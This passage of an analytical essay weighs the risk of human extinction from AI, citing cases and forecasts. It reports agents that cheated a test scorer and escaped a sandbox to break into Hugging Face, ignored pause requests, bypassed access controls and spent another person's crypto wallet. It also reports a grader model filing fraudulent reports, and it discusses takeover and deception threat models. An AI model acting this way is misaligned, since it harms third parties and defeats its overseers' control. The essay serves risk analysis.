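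Bengio and colleagues also wrote that AI could not solve mathematical problems that needed new insight, and that it lacked the numerical precision to break encryption. Five months later, an AI system found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for producing the digital signatures that computers use to check who sent a message.

HAWK was a candidate for a US cryptography standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked an attack on it in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. One researcher guided the model, mostly with advice on managing the project. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK.

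HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it in an attack, but nobody knew whether this was possible until Claude found such a symmetry. One of its agents had rejected the idea as unworkable before a second agent worked out how to use it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the key length would restore the intended protection but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

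The 60 hours is how long the AI worked, while the two hours in the February report is how long a person would need, so the two can't be compared directly. The change is probably larger than it looks from the two numbers, since human experts had missed the weakness for two years.

Some of the persistence came from people, however. In a second project, Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude at first insisted that there was nothing easy left to find. A researcher had to tell it to look for new ideas, and later had to stop it from switching to another cipher. It then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though the attack does not threaten full AES. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) judges the HAWK and AES results very different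 in quality. An AI that needs prompting to keep working on a hard problem is still some way from one that would pursue its own plan for years.

The HAWK attack is strong evidence of Claude's technical skill but no evidence of hostile intent, because Claude was working on a problem that researchers had given it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, before publishing it, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real data. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presents the discovery partly as a sign of AI's promise, although the university's researchers had helped to design HAWK.

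### Agents that did what nobody asked

The evidence on intent comes from cases where AI agents did things their developers had not authorised. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to find out what they could do, but they were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They got online, shared what they found, divided up the work and searched other companies' systems for answers. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

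*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents took part within a single week. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any of the tasks. They then spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept it.

In February, Bengio and colleagues found no report of an AI system carrying out a complete real-world cyberattack by itself. By July, OpenAI's agents had carried one out, finding previously unknown flaws and working together for days.

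The agents' judgement was much worse than their technical skill. Most of them already had the answer that OpenAI's scorer checked for. They had read about a stricter scorer online, wrongly assumed that OpenAI used it, and attacked Hugging Face to satisfy it. The extra work did not improve their scores. They also interfered with one another, and some ignored other agents' requests to pause.

OpenAI blames the break-in mainly on cheating. Training rewards an AI for a high score, so an AI that cheats without being caught learns to cheat more. OpenAI compares this to the boat-racing AI that drove in circles collecting points. On this account, the agents were trying to do well on a test and had no plan to escape human control or hurt anyone.

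But the behavior of some agents supports the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources. They stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. They did not need to value power for its own sake to do this.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* repeats the writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a true rogue AI, which has left its developer's computers and is acting to evade human control. It also raises the question of whether the AI would have resisted being switched off if that would have cost it a good score, which the incident does not settle. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just* argues that the incident is not a good test of OpenAI's methods for preventing misalignment, because the company has not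 disclosed which of them it applied to these models, and that it is much stronger evidence that containment and monitoring failed.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October. One agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something its task required. Both agents had written in their working notes that the action might be unethical or unauthorised. The second reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have stolen it.

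These agents could evidently recognise an ethical objection and carry on anyway, so teaching an AI what people consider wrong would not be enough to make it behave well. But both were trying to finish an assigned task. A human employee who ignored an ethical objection for that reason would be reckless, and perhaps a criminal, but not hostile to humanity.

Another case sounds more like rebellion, largely because of its wording. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient". An agent might do this because it resents taking orders, if it can resent anything, or because the obligation was in the way of its task. The action alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

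ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, got out of a closed test environment. Both companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too difficult or impossible. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their instructions and used some kind of deception. These counts show that such behaviour happens, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many times agents did as they were told.

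*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends studying whether AI systems have dangerous abilities, and how often and why they use them. It also points out that people might deliberately release a highly independent AI. Such an AI could cause harm without having developed a hostile goal by accident.

### Influence over people

A misaligned AI that could not yet act in the physical world might persuade people to act for it. In experiments, AI is about as persuasive as people. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which talking to an AI shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for talking to another person. In a study of political propaganda, AI-written text shifted opinions by 21 points and real propaganda written by people by 23. Conversations with an AI also reduced belief in conspiracy theories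 by about 17 points, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Larger models are only slightly more persuasive. One study found that training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.8 points to its persuasiveness. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add five or six points.

The evidence is weaker outside the laboratory. Only about 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is AI-generated. Writing a persuasive message is easy, but getting people to read it is harder, and most people also hear from those who disagree. Changing someone's answer in a survey is also much easier than getting them to build something dangerous.

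These results may be a poor guide to a takeover, though, because an AI would not have to persuade the public. It might need only a few people with the right access, and it could pay them or lie about what the work was for. In an experiment with 108 people, half an hour with an AI set up to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points.

An AI might also find it easier to influence other AIs. OpenAI found that its agents did not always distrust goals they received from other agents. When one agent hesitated over an action it thought was unauthorised, another approved the action and set a six-minute deadline. If companies let agents manage factories, bank accounts and one another, an AI that could recruit those agents would need fewer human helpers.

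### Why AI still needs people

Present AI systems run in data centres that rely on people to operate power stations, repair power lines, maintain cooling systems and replace broken equipment. Other people mine the metals, make the chips and drive the lorries that carry them. Most of these workers don't work in the AI industry, so it is easy to overlook how much AI depends on them.

If everyone stopped work tomorrow, many power stations would run short of fuel within days or weeks, and grid faults would shut down others. Chips would last much longer. If 5% of a data centre's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years (0.95^10). An AI would therefore need to secure electricity and repairs before it needed to make new chips.

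Chipmaking would be the hardest part to replace. The factories that produce the most advanced chips need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML relies on specialised suppliers in several countries. An AI could stockpile chips to delay the problem, but it would eventually have to rebuild this industry with robots or invent a simpler one.

Robots could not do this now. By February 2026, the best AI models for robots could follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in a room they had not seen before, if people had carefully arranged the conditions. They still did badly with unusually shaped objects and unexpected events. Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not yet do useful household work with a robot. Anthropic has since worked with Andon Labs to test how well AI models can fly a drone, but steering a machine requires far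 fewer skills than repairing one.

A power station is a much harder place to work than a kitchen. If a repair there has 20 steps and a robot has a 95% chance of completing each one, it will finish the whole repair only 36% of the time. To finish 90% of its repairs, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. Occasional failures would be acceptable if another robot could fix them, but a bad failure might damage equipment that no robot could replace. The robots would also need repairs.

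The February evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI could survive without people today, but it gives little idea of how long AI will continue to need them. Bengio and colleagues' judgements about mathematics and hacking were out of date within months. Robotics could also change quickly if better AI is the main thing missing. That change is more likely to take years, because even a perfectly designed robot has to be built in large numbers, and a robot cannot practise a repair millions of times in an afternoon as software can practise a game.

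For now, AI's dependence on people is probably humanity's best protection against extinction by AI. The ability to operate without people was one of RAND's four requirements, and the one present systems are furthest from meeting. But an AI that had already taken control could force people to do the work it depended on while it built replacements, so they could lose their freedom even while its dependence kept them alive for a time.

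### When defenders have AI too

People defending against an AI attack will have AI too, and usually more of it than the attacker, since companies and governments own most of the world's computers. They can look for weaknesses before an attacker does and change their defences after each failure. People who argue that AI will cause extinction often imagine a brilliant attacker facing today's defences instead.

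The HAWK case went well for defenders. The weakness came to light while HAWK was still a candidate, so nobody had to change any software. The same discovery ten years later, when banks and governments might have relied on HAWK, could have been very damaging.

Software security is the best field for measuring the race between attackers and defenders, because researchers count both the flaws they find and the ones attackers use. AI gives defenders some advantages. It is better at finding flaws when it can read the source code, and results from tests with source code do not reliably carry over to software whose code is hidden. A company can let an AI read all of its private code, which an outsider normally cannot do, and can test a program before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues also mention proposals to have AI rewrite large amounts of old software so that it contains fewer flaws.

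But Anthropic warned in July that AI was finding so many bugs that people were struggling to check and fix them all.

This matters because faster discovery can make software less safe if repairs stay slow. The following example is invented. Defenders find a flaw on day 10, attackers find it on day 30, and it takes 60 days from the defenders' discovery to get a fix to every user. AI then speeds up discovery tenfold for both sides:

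| Situation | Defenders find the flaw | Attackers find the flaw | Every user has the fix | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 70 | 40 |
| Faster discovery only | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 61 | 58 |
| Discovery and repair both faster | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | 4 |

Defenders find the flaw first in every row, but they are worse off in the second because AI saves them nine days and saves attackers 27. If AI also makes repairs ten times faster, as in the third row, almost all the danger disappears.

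Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that researchers record, which suggests that most flaws are of little use to attackers or that defenders deal with them in time. But the number of recorded flaws has grown for years, so the number exploited can rise sharply even if the share stays the same. In a hypothetical example where attackers exploit 1% of recorded flaws, an increase from 50,000 recorded flaws to 100,000 would raise the number exploited from 500 to 1,000. These counts also leave out attacks that nobody has noticed.

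Defenders face some problems that attackers do not. A hospital must be sure that a security tool will not shut down its equipment, while a criminal can use a hacking tool that often fails. People also have to check what AI produces. Claude took a week to find its attack on the weakened version of AES, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

If people hand the checking to AI as well, they have to trust that AI. In October 2026, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings. In the hospital data case, an automated grader did not consistently flag the agent's behaviour. An AI defender that shares the attacker's faults could miss what people most need it to catch, so using several systems from different developers might be safer.

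OpenAI learned from its failures and restricted its models' internet access, improved its graders and extended its monitoring. But people can adapt only to failures they notice and understand. An internal team saw some of the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, and the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the break-in public. The company learned of some other incidents only months after they happened.

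The agents that did all this were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could still stop them once it found out. If an AI seeking permanent control defeated its defenders once, they might not get the chance to learn from it. Judging by models in which attackers respond to defences, such an AI would also choose when and what to attack based on how defenders usually behave.

Software is also unusually easy to defend after an attack. A company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. AI might shorten the research, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine. Being able to defend software would therefore not guarantee being able to stop a disease. However, a cyberattack alone would leave most people alive, so an AI trying to cause extinction would at some point have to act in the physical world, where it is less capable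 than it is on computers.

### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that many discussions of AI risk confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago but can do vastly more because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. On this view, a very intelligent AI with no access to money, machines or important decisions would not be very dangerous, so people should focus on limiting the power they give to AI.

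Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to gain power slowly, because organisations take years to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes could kill people. An AI would have to do well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one. If it interpreted its instructions in absurd or harmful ways, it would probably fail in those minor jobs, long before anyone let it run a power grid.

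Bengio and colleagues also treat an AI's surroundings as a separate part of the risk. This part depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A model that answers customers' questions has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than the same model with control of a cloud computing service.

The usual reply is that intelligence is one of the best ways to get power. OpenAI's agents gained internet access, control of a research cluster and entry to Hugging Face's systems without permission, by finding flaws that people had missed. An AI that wanted power could also deliberately do well in minor jobs to earn trust, and testing has become less reliable as models have got better at recognising tests.

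People may also give AI power with little resistance. Bengio and colleagues describe competitive pressure on companies to put AI into important roles early and spend less on safeguards. The caution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect has been common in medicine and aviation, where regulators demand it, but is weaker in an industry whose companies fear falling behind their competitors.

The Hugging Face incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect: the agents' intelligence got them a great deal of power for about two weeks but did not help them keep it. They gained only access to computers, and they lost it when OpenAI shut down the tests, locked away the model and rebuilt its defences. They had no robots, loyal employees or electricity supply of their own.

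## Whether an AI in control would kill everyone

Unlike a plague, a misaligned AI would have goals, and if it gained lasting control of the world, people's survival would depend on them. Killing everyone may not be one of those goals or help achieve them, so an AI able to find the last survivors might still leave them alone.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes "low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

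Greenblatt defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, except through deals with people that the AIs go on to honour. He defines extinction as every human dying as a result within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI, without their consent, rewires their minds so thoroughly that they become someone else, but not if they agree to be "uploaded", meaning that a computer runs a copy of their brain. Humanity would arguably be extinct under this report's definition if only willing uploads remained, so his 25% may be slightly too low for this comparison.

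### Why it might kill people

An AI might kill people to win or keep power. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI would have more reason to do this, because it would be less sure of winning otherwise. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists what survivors might do against such an AI, including launching missiles and building a competitor. But mass killing could provoke people who might otherwise have cooperated, and an AI might need human allies for a while. Greenblatt points out that in *AI 2027* the AIs would have gained nothing by attacking early, since their power was growing anyway.

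After taking control, an AI might kill people as a side effect of its industry. Its factories and power stations could produce enough heat to boil the oceans, or it could use up the living world for energy and materials. Greenblatt expects this to kill everyone if the AI has no reason at all to keep people alive.

An AI might also want people dead, or want to change them in ways that amount to death. It might develop strange preferences about humans because they feature so heavily in its training. Greenblatt considers this unlikely.

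### What it would cost to spare them

Greenblatt's main argument for human survival is that keeping people alive would take the AI little time and few resources. It would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that an AI that planned to spread through space would be giving up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. For comparison, a billionth of the world's yearly economic output of roughly $100 trillion is $100,000, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals they will never see.

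Even this sacrifice could be too much for an AI in a great hurry, or for AIs racing one another, if any that slowed down would lose. An AI might also care slightly about people but never act on that. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even ones that need few resources.

An AI might spare people because its training made it care about them slightly, or because someone else would reward it for doing so. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would give it something in return for living humans. It might also engage in "acausal trade", a speculative idea in which two parties who cannot communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other will do the same.

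Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive to spare people at 85%, and the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 15%. The chance that an AI has a motive and acts on it is then 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. He adds a little for the possibility that the AI does not want rapid industrial growth. His estimates for each cause of death are:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths short of extinction |
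|---|---|---|
| Side effects of industry | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill or transform people | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, including any extinction |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of people killed is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about 51%.

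These figures depend heavily on trade with beings nobody has ever detected. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend even one part in ten billion of its resources on people at 35%. He thought it 75% likely that trade would give it a reason to, provided that it cared about such trade and nobody offered more for some other outcome. Without trade, the chance that an AI has a motive falls from 85% to 35%, and the chance that it has one and acts on it falls from 72% to about 30%. Greenblatt has also become slightly less optimistic, and now puts the chance that industry would kill most people at 35%, up from 25%.

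### The case that everyone would die

Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". The AI could take the Earth's resources as well as the much greater resources elsewhere. If it surrounded the sun with machines to collect all the sun's energy, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another that could threaten the first, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

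Greenblatt agrees with Soares that a completely indifferent AI would probably cause extinction, but they disagree about how likely complete indifference is. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it safe. A reader of Greenblatt's essay argues similarly that training that gave the AI real concern for people would probably also have prevented the takeover. The reader puts the chance that an AI would have any reason to spare people, including trade, at no more than 10% to 15%.

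A takeover would be evidence that training had gone wrong, but the AI could still care a little about people and much more about something else, just as farmers who clear a forest may be fond of the birds in it.

Paul Christiano replied to Soares that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but that this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a slight preference for or against people would matter more. He also doubts that a very powerful AI would need to kill people to be safe from them, since it could protect itself with less than a trillionth of its resources.

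Christiano thinks people would be most likely to die in a war between AIs. Cooperating AIs could wait a few days before stripping the Earth of resources and lose almost nothing, but an AI at war could be defeated because of the delay. It might therefore strip the Earth as fast as it could, even if it would have preferred to spare people. This is a reason to doubt that several competing AIs would be safer than one, at least if all of them are misaligned.

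Soares answered that his argument covered only an AI completely indifferent to humans. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expected it to replace humans with an imitation that suited it better, which he counts as killing them. He also said he was not highly confident in ruling out a small future for humanity, such as life in an alien zoo. The online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, is firmer, calling it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone.

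Another of Greenblatt's readers explains why a slight preference might make no difference. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends all their fruit money on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, and an AI might prefer the galaxy to the human race. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, the kind that would make most people refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, however much they could do with it. Nobody knows which kind of concern, if any, training would produce in an AI that powerful.

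### Levin's higher estimate

John Clark Levin published a response to Greenblatt in 2026 that predicts either very few deaths or almost total extinction. These estimates do not assume that a takeover has happened:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

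If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. Levin gives no calculation for the 89%, but it fits the other figures if every outcome in the first two rows is a takeover, none in the third is, and half of humanity dies on average in the second:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 = 0.89

On this reading, the 89% leaves out any takeover that kills almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the last row, the expected share of people killed would fall to about 70%.

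Levin argues that people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, so an AI would have to either exterminate them or lose. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they have too many patients, and an army protects civilians until it is beaten. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, although about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

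Unlike the passengers on an airliner, however, people are not all in one place. They might also never fight the AI if it had won their trust first, as in *AI 2027*.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would carefully weigh the downsides of killing people against those of sparing them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to satisfy a scorer that OpenAI was not using, so an AI might well do something terrible for no benefit. This is a good objection to the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few resources. But an AI with such poor judgement would also find it harder to take over.

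### How people have treated other species

Both sides of this argument appeal to how humans treat animals. Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like them. Christiano points out that people are willing to spend money to preserve the environment.

Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, used a list of 989 species known to have died out in the past 500 years, about 0.6% of the 163,022 species that conservationists have assessed. The true losses are higher, because many species disappeared before anyone recorded them. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (2023) estimates that people have wiped out 1,300 to 1,500 bird species since late in the last ice age, or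 about 12% of the total.

People seldom meant to drive other species extinct. They hunted some animals for food, cleared the land where others lived, and brought rats and cats to islands where the birds had never met a predator. These deaths resemble the human deaths that Greenblatt and Soares expect an AI's industry to cause.

People have also worked hard to save species. Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* that the act had prevented about 291 extinctions since 1973. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites an estimate that birds and mammals would have died out about three to four times as fast without conservation.

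Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates?*, looked at 141 species of bird and mammal that had fallen below 50 individuals in the wild since 1950. Conservationists had helped 51 of them directly, for example by controlling predators or breeding the animals in captivity. Of these, 31 recovered to at least 100 individuals and six died out. Of the 90 species that got no direct help, two recovered and 33 died out. This was not a controlled experiment, and conservationists may have chosen species with better prospects, but the difference is very large.

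The 90 species also illustrate Greenblatt's worry about small priorities. Many people would have been sorry to see these animals disappear, and saving some of them might have cost very little, but nobody intervened directly. An AI would be less likely to overlook humans, because there are billions of them and it would have learned most of what it knew from their writing.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Wiens and Saban found that 76% of the plant and animal genera (groups of closely related species) lost in the past 500 years lived only on islands, although islands hold only about 20% of species. Humans live on every continent, and species that widespread have usually survived contact with people. But being widespread would not protect humans from an AI that changed the climate of the whole planet. People also have selfish reasons to preserve some of the living world, because they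 need it for food and clean air, whereas an AI might not need it at all.

Humans would be more dangerous to an AI than endangered birds are to people, because humans could build a rival AI. Unlike the birds, they could also offer to work for the AI, but Soares thinks these offers would soon be worthless because the AI could build better workers.

Conservation depends on human feelings about animals, which came from human evolution and culture. An AI's feelings about people, if it had any, would come from its training. The human record with other species shows that a powerful species can destroy weaker ones by accident and also pay to save them, but it is very little evidence of how often an AI would do either.

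In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) bases a forecast partly on what happened to other species. Depending on which animals he counts, between 0% and 67% of species died out because a much more intelligent one had appeared, with a weighted average of about 7%. He combines this with other comparisons, such as past inventions and the power of governments over individuals. The averages give a 0.03% to 4% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070, but suggest that AI would control 16% to 26% of the resources people have now. He describes the exercise as rough, and most of the comparisons involve things far less capable than a superintelligence.

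### Survival without control

If Greenblatt is right, three takeovers out of four would leave some people alive. If the chance of a takeover were 20%, a figure used here only for illustration, the chance of a takeover that causes extinction would be 5%, and the chance that people survive under AI control would be 15%. On the reading of Levin's figures above, 78% of takeovers lead to extinction or near-extinction (0.29 / 0.37). With the same 20% chance of a takeover, the chance of one with that result would be almost 16%, and the chance of one that leads to neither would be about 4%.

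Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, divides the danger more evenly in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else will permanently limit what humanity can become, which adds 24% (0.8 × 0.3). That 24% includes nuclear war and human dictators as well as AIs that are only partly misaligned.

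In the formula p = c × g × e, e for a plague depends on how far the disease spreads and how many infected people it kills, both of which scientists can measure. For an AI that already has control, e depends mostly on its goals, so better evidence about what AI can do would not settle the disagreement between Greenblatt and Soares.

Greenblatt and Christiano both think this disagreement should make little difference to how seriously people take the danger. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Greenblatt expects the future to be much worse after a takeover even if nobody dies. For example, people might live in shelters while the AI destroyed the rest of the biosphere, and they would survive only as long as it wanted them to.

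An AI takeover that killed nobody would still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition if it left people with no way to recover what they had lost. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not be one, because the survivors could rebuild, as survivors of the Black Death did.

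## How forecasters rank the threats

The best-known ranking of threats to humanity comes from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He attributed most of that risk to misaligned AI, at 1 in 10, and engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000. According to New Space Economy, he thinks the risks people create are about a thousand times greater than all natural risks combined.

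Ord's figures are personal judgements, and they cover every existential catastrophe, including takeovers that leave people alive. His 1 in 10 for AI is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everybody. If only a quarter of AI catastrophes killed everyone, as Greenblatt guesses for takeovers, that chance would be 1 in 40. This is slightly below Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, though some of those catastrophes might also leave survivors, and 250 times his figure for natural pandemics.

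### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collected estimates from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or extinction risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the bonuses described in the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* depended partly on how well people predicted what other participants would say.

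The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%.

AI experts gave extinction by AI a 3% chance, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. For nuclear war, the figures were 0.55% and 0.074%. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered diseases at 0.01%. There was no separate extinction forecast for man-made climate change.

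The experts' figures are about eight times as high as the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times as high for nuclear war, but the two groups nearly agree on how these threats compare. Both think AI is a little over five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The institute also found that people who gave high figures for one threat tended to give high figures for the others, so much of the gap between the groups may come from how readily people expect disaster in general.

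Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details of the forecast were forgotten. The people most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators, so events over the next few years may not settle who is right about extinction.

### How well the participants predicted AI

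By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

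The participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, expecting them to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as they actually did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

The institute found no link between participants' accuracy so far and their views on extinction, so the experts' better record on AI is weak evidence for their 3% estimate. Someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve can still be right about whether it will kill everyone. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If AI able to take over arrives decades earlier than they expected, it will have more years before 2100 to cause extinction. That possibility is a reason to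 raise their estimates, though it's unclear by how much.

### Surveys of AI researchers

More than half of the AI researchers in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is an opinion about policy, which they could hold for reasons unrelated to extinction.

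*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that is still the usual source for the probability of extinction from AI. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some respondents gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that some respondents had outcomes other than extinction in mind, so their figures for extinction alone would be lower. Her team repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

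### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study of 17 threats to health this century. It singled out two that could cause extinction: malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. It placed climate change and natural pandemics in a lower tier, along with threats such as smoking and obesity. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century (Dockrill 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*).

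The commission's subject is people who misuse AI, which some coverage missed. McIntyre (2026), in *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100*, describes a different danger, an AI with a "goal of erasing humanity". According to Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, the study's odds of extinction by AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, both come from the 2022 tournament, so they are not an independent estimate.

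For the lower tier, the commission counted disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. It compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one for each threat from 2025 to 2100, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. Obesity had the largest difference, at 23.1 billion DALYs.

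Extinction by AI would not rank first by this measure. If it took 40 healthy years from each of 8.2 billion people, the loss would be 328 billion DALYs. A 0.4% chance of this is an expected loss of 1.3 billion DALYs, and a 3% chance is an expected loss of 9.8 billion. At these probabilities, AI ranks above obesity only if extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it causes, for example because it also prevents future generations.

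### Warnings from AI researchers

Hundreds of prominent people signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The statement gave no probabilities and did not rank the three risks, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

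Some researchers have since given much higher figures than the tournament's participants. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News. His estimate covers the next decade, while the AI experts' 3% covers the rest of the century.

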